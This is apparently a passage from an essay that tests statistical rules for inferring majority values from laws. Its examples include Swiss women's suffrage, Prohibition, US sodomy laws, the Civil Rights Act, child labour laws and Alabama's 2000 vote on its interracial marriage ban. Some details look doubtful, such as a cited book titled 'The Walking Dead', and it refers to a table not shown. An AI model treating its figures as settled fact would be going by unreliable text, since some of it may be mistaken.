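Men were about 48% of Swiss adults, so between 32% and 84% of all adults supported the exclusion, depending on what women thought. Most adults opposed it only if about 66% or more of women wanted the vote. Advisory votes provide some evidence that they did. About 85% of participating women in Geneva in 1952 and about 73% in Basel in 1954 favoured women's suffrage. Both are cities, and women in rural cantons may have been less keen, so a national majority against exclusion was likely but not certain.

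Switzerland's exclusion of women from voting is the strongest result for the pedigree test. Women were a large enough group to reverse the majority, unlike Black Virginians or the inmates of one state's institutions. Other countries' laws also supported a discount, since women could vote almost everywhere else in Europe. In 1971 about 66% of male Swiss voters approved women's suffrage.

### Prohibition before and after the speakeasies

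The US House approved the Prohibition amendment in December 1917 by 282 votes to 128, and the Senate by 47 to 8. By the time the ban took effect in January 1920, 45 of the 48 states had ratified the amendment. With the ratio of 20 from the earlier amendment example, ratification would raise the probability of majority support from 50% to 95%, and a weight of 0.98 hardly changes this.

Ohio's legislature ratified the Prohibition amendment, but Ohioans rejected its decision in a November 1919 referendum by 479 votes out of about a million, which should have worried an observer at the time. The exclusion of most women from federal elections when Congress acted was no reason to discount the amendment, because women were more likely than men to favour Prohibition.

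In 1930 Prohibition still passed the tests of rank, supermajority and recency. Herbert Hoover, who supported it, had beaten an opponent of it in the 1928 presidential election, and in 1929 Congress had raised the maximum sentence for a first offence of selling alcohol from six months to five years. Only the enforcement test revealed a serious problem, and even that result depended on the measure used. Federal prosecutors brought tens of thousands of liquor cases a year, which was a large number in absolute terms but small compared with the number of drinks sold. Courts settled many of them quickly with guilty pleas and small fines, and New York, Montana and Wisconsin had repealed their own enforcement laws.

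The enforcement score of 0.2 cuts the ratio from 20 to 1.8 and the probability of majority support from 95% to 65%. That is still too high if most Americans had turned against Prohibition. To lower it further, the observer would need a separate likelihood ratio for the evidence that millions of people openly bought alcohol. The 1930 magazine poll suggested support for changing the law, although it counted only ballots that readers chose to return. About 73% of voters supported repeal in 1933.

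### What the sodomy laws condemned

Peterson, in *The Walking Dead*, notes that every state has at some time made sodomy a crime. In early 1961 all 50 states still did. Illinois repealed its ban that year, and 21 more states followed in the decade after the 1969 Stonewall uprising. About half of the states still had such laws in the 1980s.

The unanimity in 1961 is weaker evidence than it looks, because legislators had originally aimed these laws at non-procreative sex in general, as *Lawrence v. Texas* noted. *Lessons from Lawrence* adds that surviving records of nineteenth-century prosecutions mostly involve force, children, animals or unequal status. States began to single out same-sex couples only in the last third of the twentieth century. An observer in 1961 could infer that Americans had long condemned certain acts, but would need other evidence to infer what they thought of gay relationships.

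The evidence from enforcement is also mixed. Peterson describes a large rise in arrests during the twentieth century as more gay men moved to cities, followed by weaker enforcement in many big cities after Stonewall. Private sex between consenting adults was always hard to detect. The police who arrested Michael Hardwick in an Atlanta bedroom in 1982 were there for another reason, and the prosecutor did not pursue the case.

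Georgia's law, which carried up to 20 years in prison, has a fairly high age score in 1986 because legislators had rewritten it in 1968. The *Bowers* majority relied on the laws of 1868, although sodomy laws had been disappearing since 1961. But polls in 1986 showed support for legal gay sex falling sharply during the AIDS epidemic. Anyone choosing between the legal trend and the polls would have had to decide whether the fall in support would last.

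### Both controls fail

The Civil Rights Act passed the House by 289 votes to 126 and the Senate by 73 to 27. It gets a weight of only 0.40 because civil rights organisations lobbied hard for it and the people they represented gained a great deal, and the capture rule applies to them in the same way as to Virginia's superintendents.

The child labour rules fail for the same reason. The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 restricted interstate trade in goods made by children under 16. Trade unions and northern textile mills supported it partly because it would raise costs for southern competitors. Another scorer might lower the weight further by treating working children, who could not vote, as the group the law burdened. In 1918 a North Carolina father had persuaded the Supreme Court to void an earlier federal ban so that his sons could keep working in a cotton mill.

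The rank test would also have led to a false discount. Congress proposed a child labour amendment in 1924, but only 28 of the necessary 36 states had ratified it by 1938. Polls in the 1930s found clear majorities in favour, so the amendment failed mostly because the Constitution is hard to amend.

The test of legislative debate also gives the wrong result for one of the Civil Rights Act's most lasting provisions. In February 1964 Howard Smith, a Virginia congressman who opposed the bill, moved to add "sex" to its ban on job discrimination. The House agreed the same day, 168 to 133, without having held hearings on the change. That history is a fair reason to doubt that the provision reflected public demand in 1964, but discounting it would have meant missing a value that Americans have kept for more than 60 years.

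Ignoring a group's gains when equally well-organised opponents fought the law would repair the weights of these two laws, but it would also give full weight to the US sugar quotas, which confectionery companies have fought for decades. Southern senators and manufacturers fought the two laws, while nobody organised on behalf of the inmates, so both controls would get a weight of 1 and the average success rate would rise from 37.5% to 87.5%. Testing the change only on the ten entries in the table would show this improvement but not the problem with the sugar quotas.

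Looking for conflicts between a law's wording and its purpose also fails to separate the controls from the repudiated laws. The stated purpose of Virginia's act was to protect "racial integrity", but it let nonwhite people of different races marry each other. The Civil Rights Act exempted boarding houses with up to five rooms for rent if the owner lived there, and the child labour rules exempted most farm work. The observer would still have to find out why each law's wording departed from its purpose.

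### Discounts that misjudge the majority

The observer set out to estimate what most adults wanted at the time. By that standard, only two of the six discounts on repudiated laws are probably right, those on Prohibition in 1930 and on the exclusion of Swiss women. All six look like successes because the label "repudiated" comes from later history.

Most Virginians probably still supported their state's ban on interracial marriage in 1967. No national poll covered sterilisation in 1927, but in a 1937 poll by *Fortune* magazine about two thirds of Americans favoured sterilising people then called mental defectives. The sodomy laws probably had majority support in 1961, and polls suggest that Georgia's still did in 1986. California's marriage ban, which the rule failed to discount, was probably popular in 1948 too, since only 4% of Americans approved of interracial marriage ten years later.

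The discounts are easier to defend as estimates of considered judgment, because legislators did not have to listen to the people these laws burdened. But nobody in 1967 could have known how far white Americans would change their minds. Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021) puts approval at 20% in 1968, with 17% of white adults and 56% of nonwhite adults approving. Approval jumped from 48% to 64% in 1997, the first year most white adults approved. A researcher using opinion polls to label the marriage bans in 1980 would not have called them repudiated.

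### Alabama votes on a void ban

In 2000, Alabama voters decided whether to remove the ban on interracial marriage from the state constitution. The ban had been unenforceable since *Loving*, so the vote was symbolic. According to Ballotpedia's *Alabama Interracial Marriage, Amendment 2 (2000)*, 801,725 people (59.5%) voted to remove it and 545,933 (40.5%) voted to keep it.

Pew Charitable Trusts' *Alabama Voters to Decide Fate of Miscegenation Ban* (2000) reported an earlier poll in which nearly two thirds of respondents favoured removing the ban, but only 31% of white respondents approved of interracial marriage. Supporting its removal therefore did not mean approving of the marriages, just as disapproving of them in 1968 had not always meant wanting to make them a crime.

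The overall result was fairly close to the poll, but white voters may have behaved differently from what surveys suggested. If a quarter of those voting were Black and 90% of them voted for removal, then only about 49% of the other voters did. *Measuring the Difference Between White Voting and Polling on Interracial Marriage* (Altman and Klinkner, 2007) estimated statistically how white people had voted in such referendums, and found a dramatic difference from what earlier surveys would have predicted. Inferring individual votes from results for whole areas can go wrong, but the finding gives reason to doubt polls on subjects where people may be ashamed of their answers.

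ArcaMax's *Other states, like Arizona, could resurrect laws on abortion, LGBTQ+ issues* reports that Alabama's constitution contained the old language on interracial marriage and segregated schools until 2022. A system that read the constitution in 2021 without checking for later amendments could have counted the marriage ban as evidence of Alabamians' current values, 21 years after they voted to abolish it.
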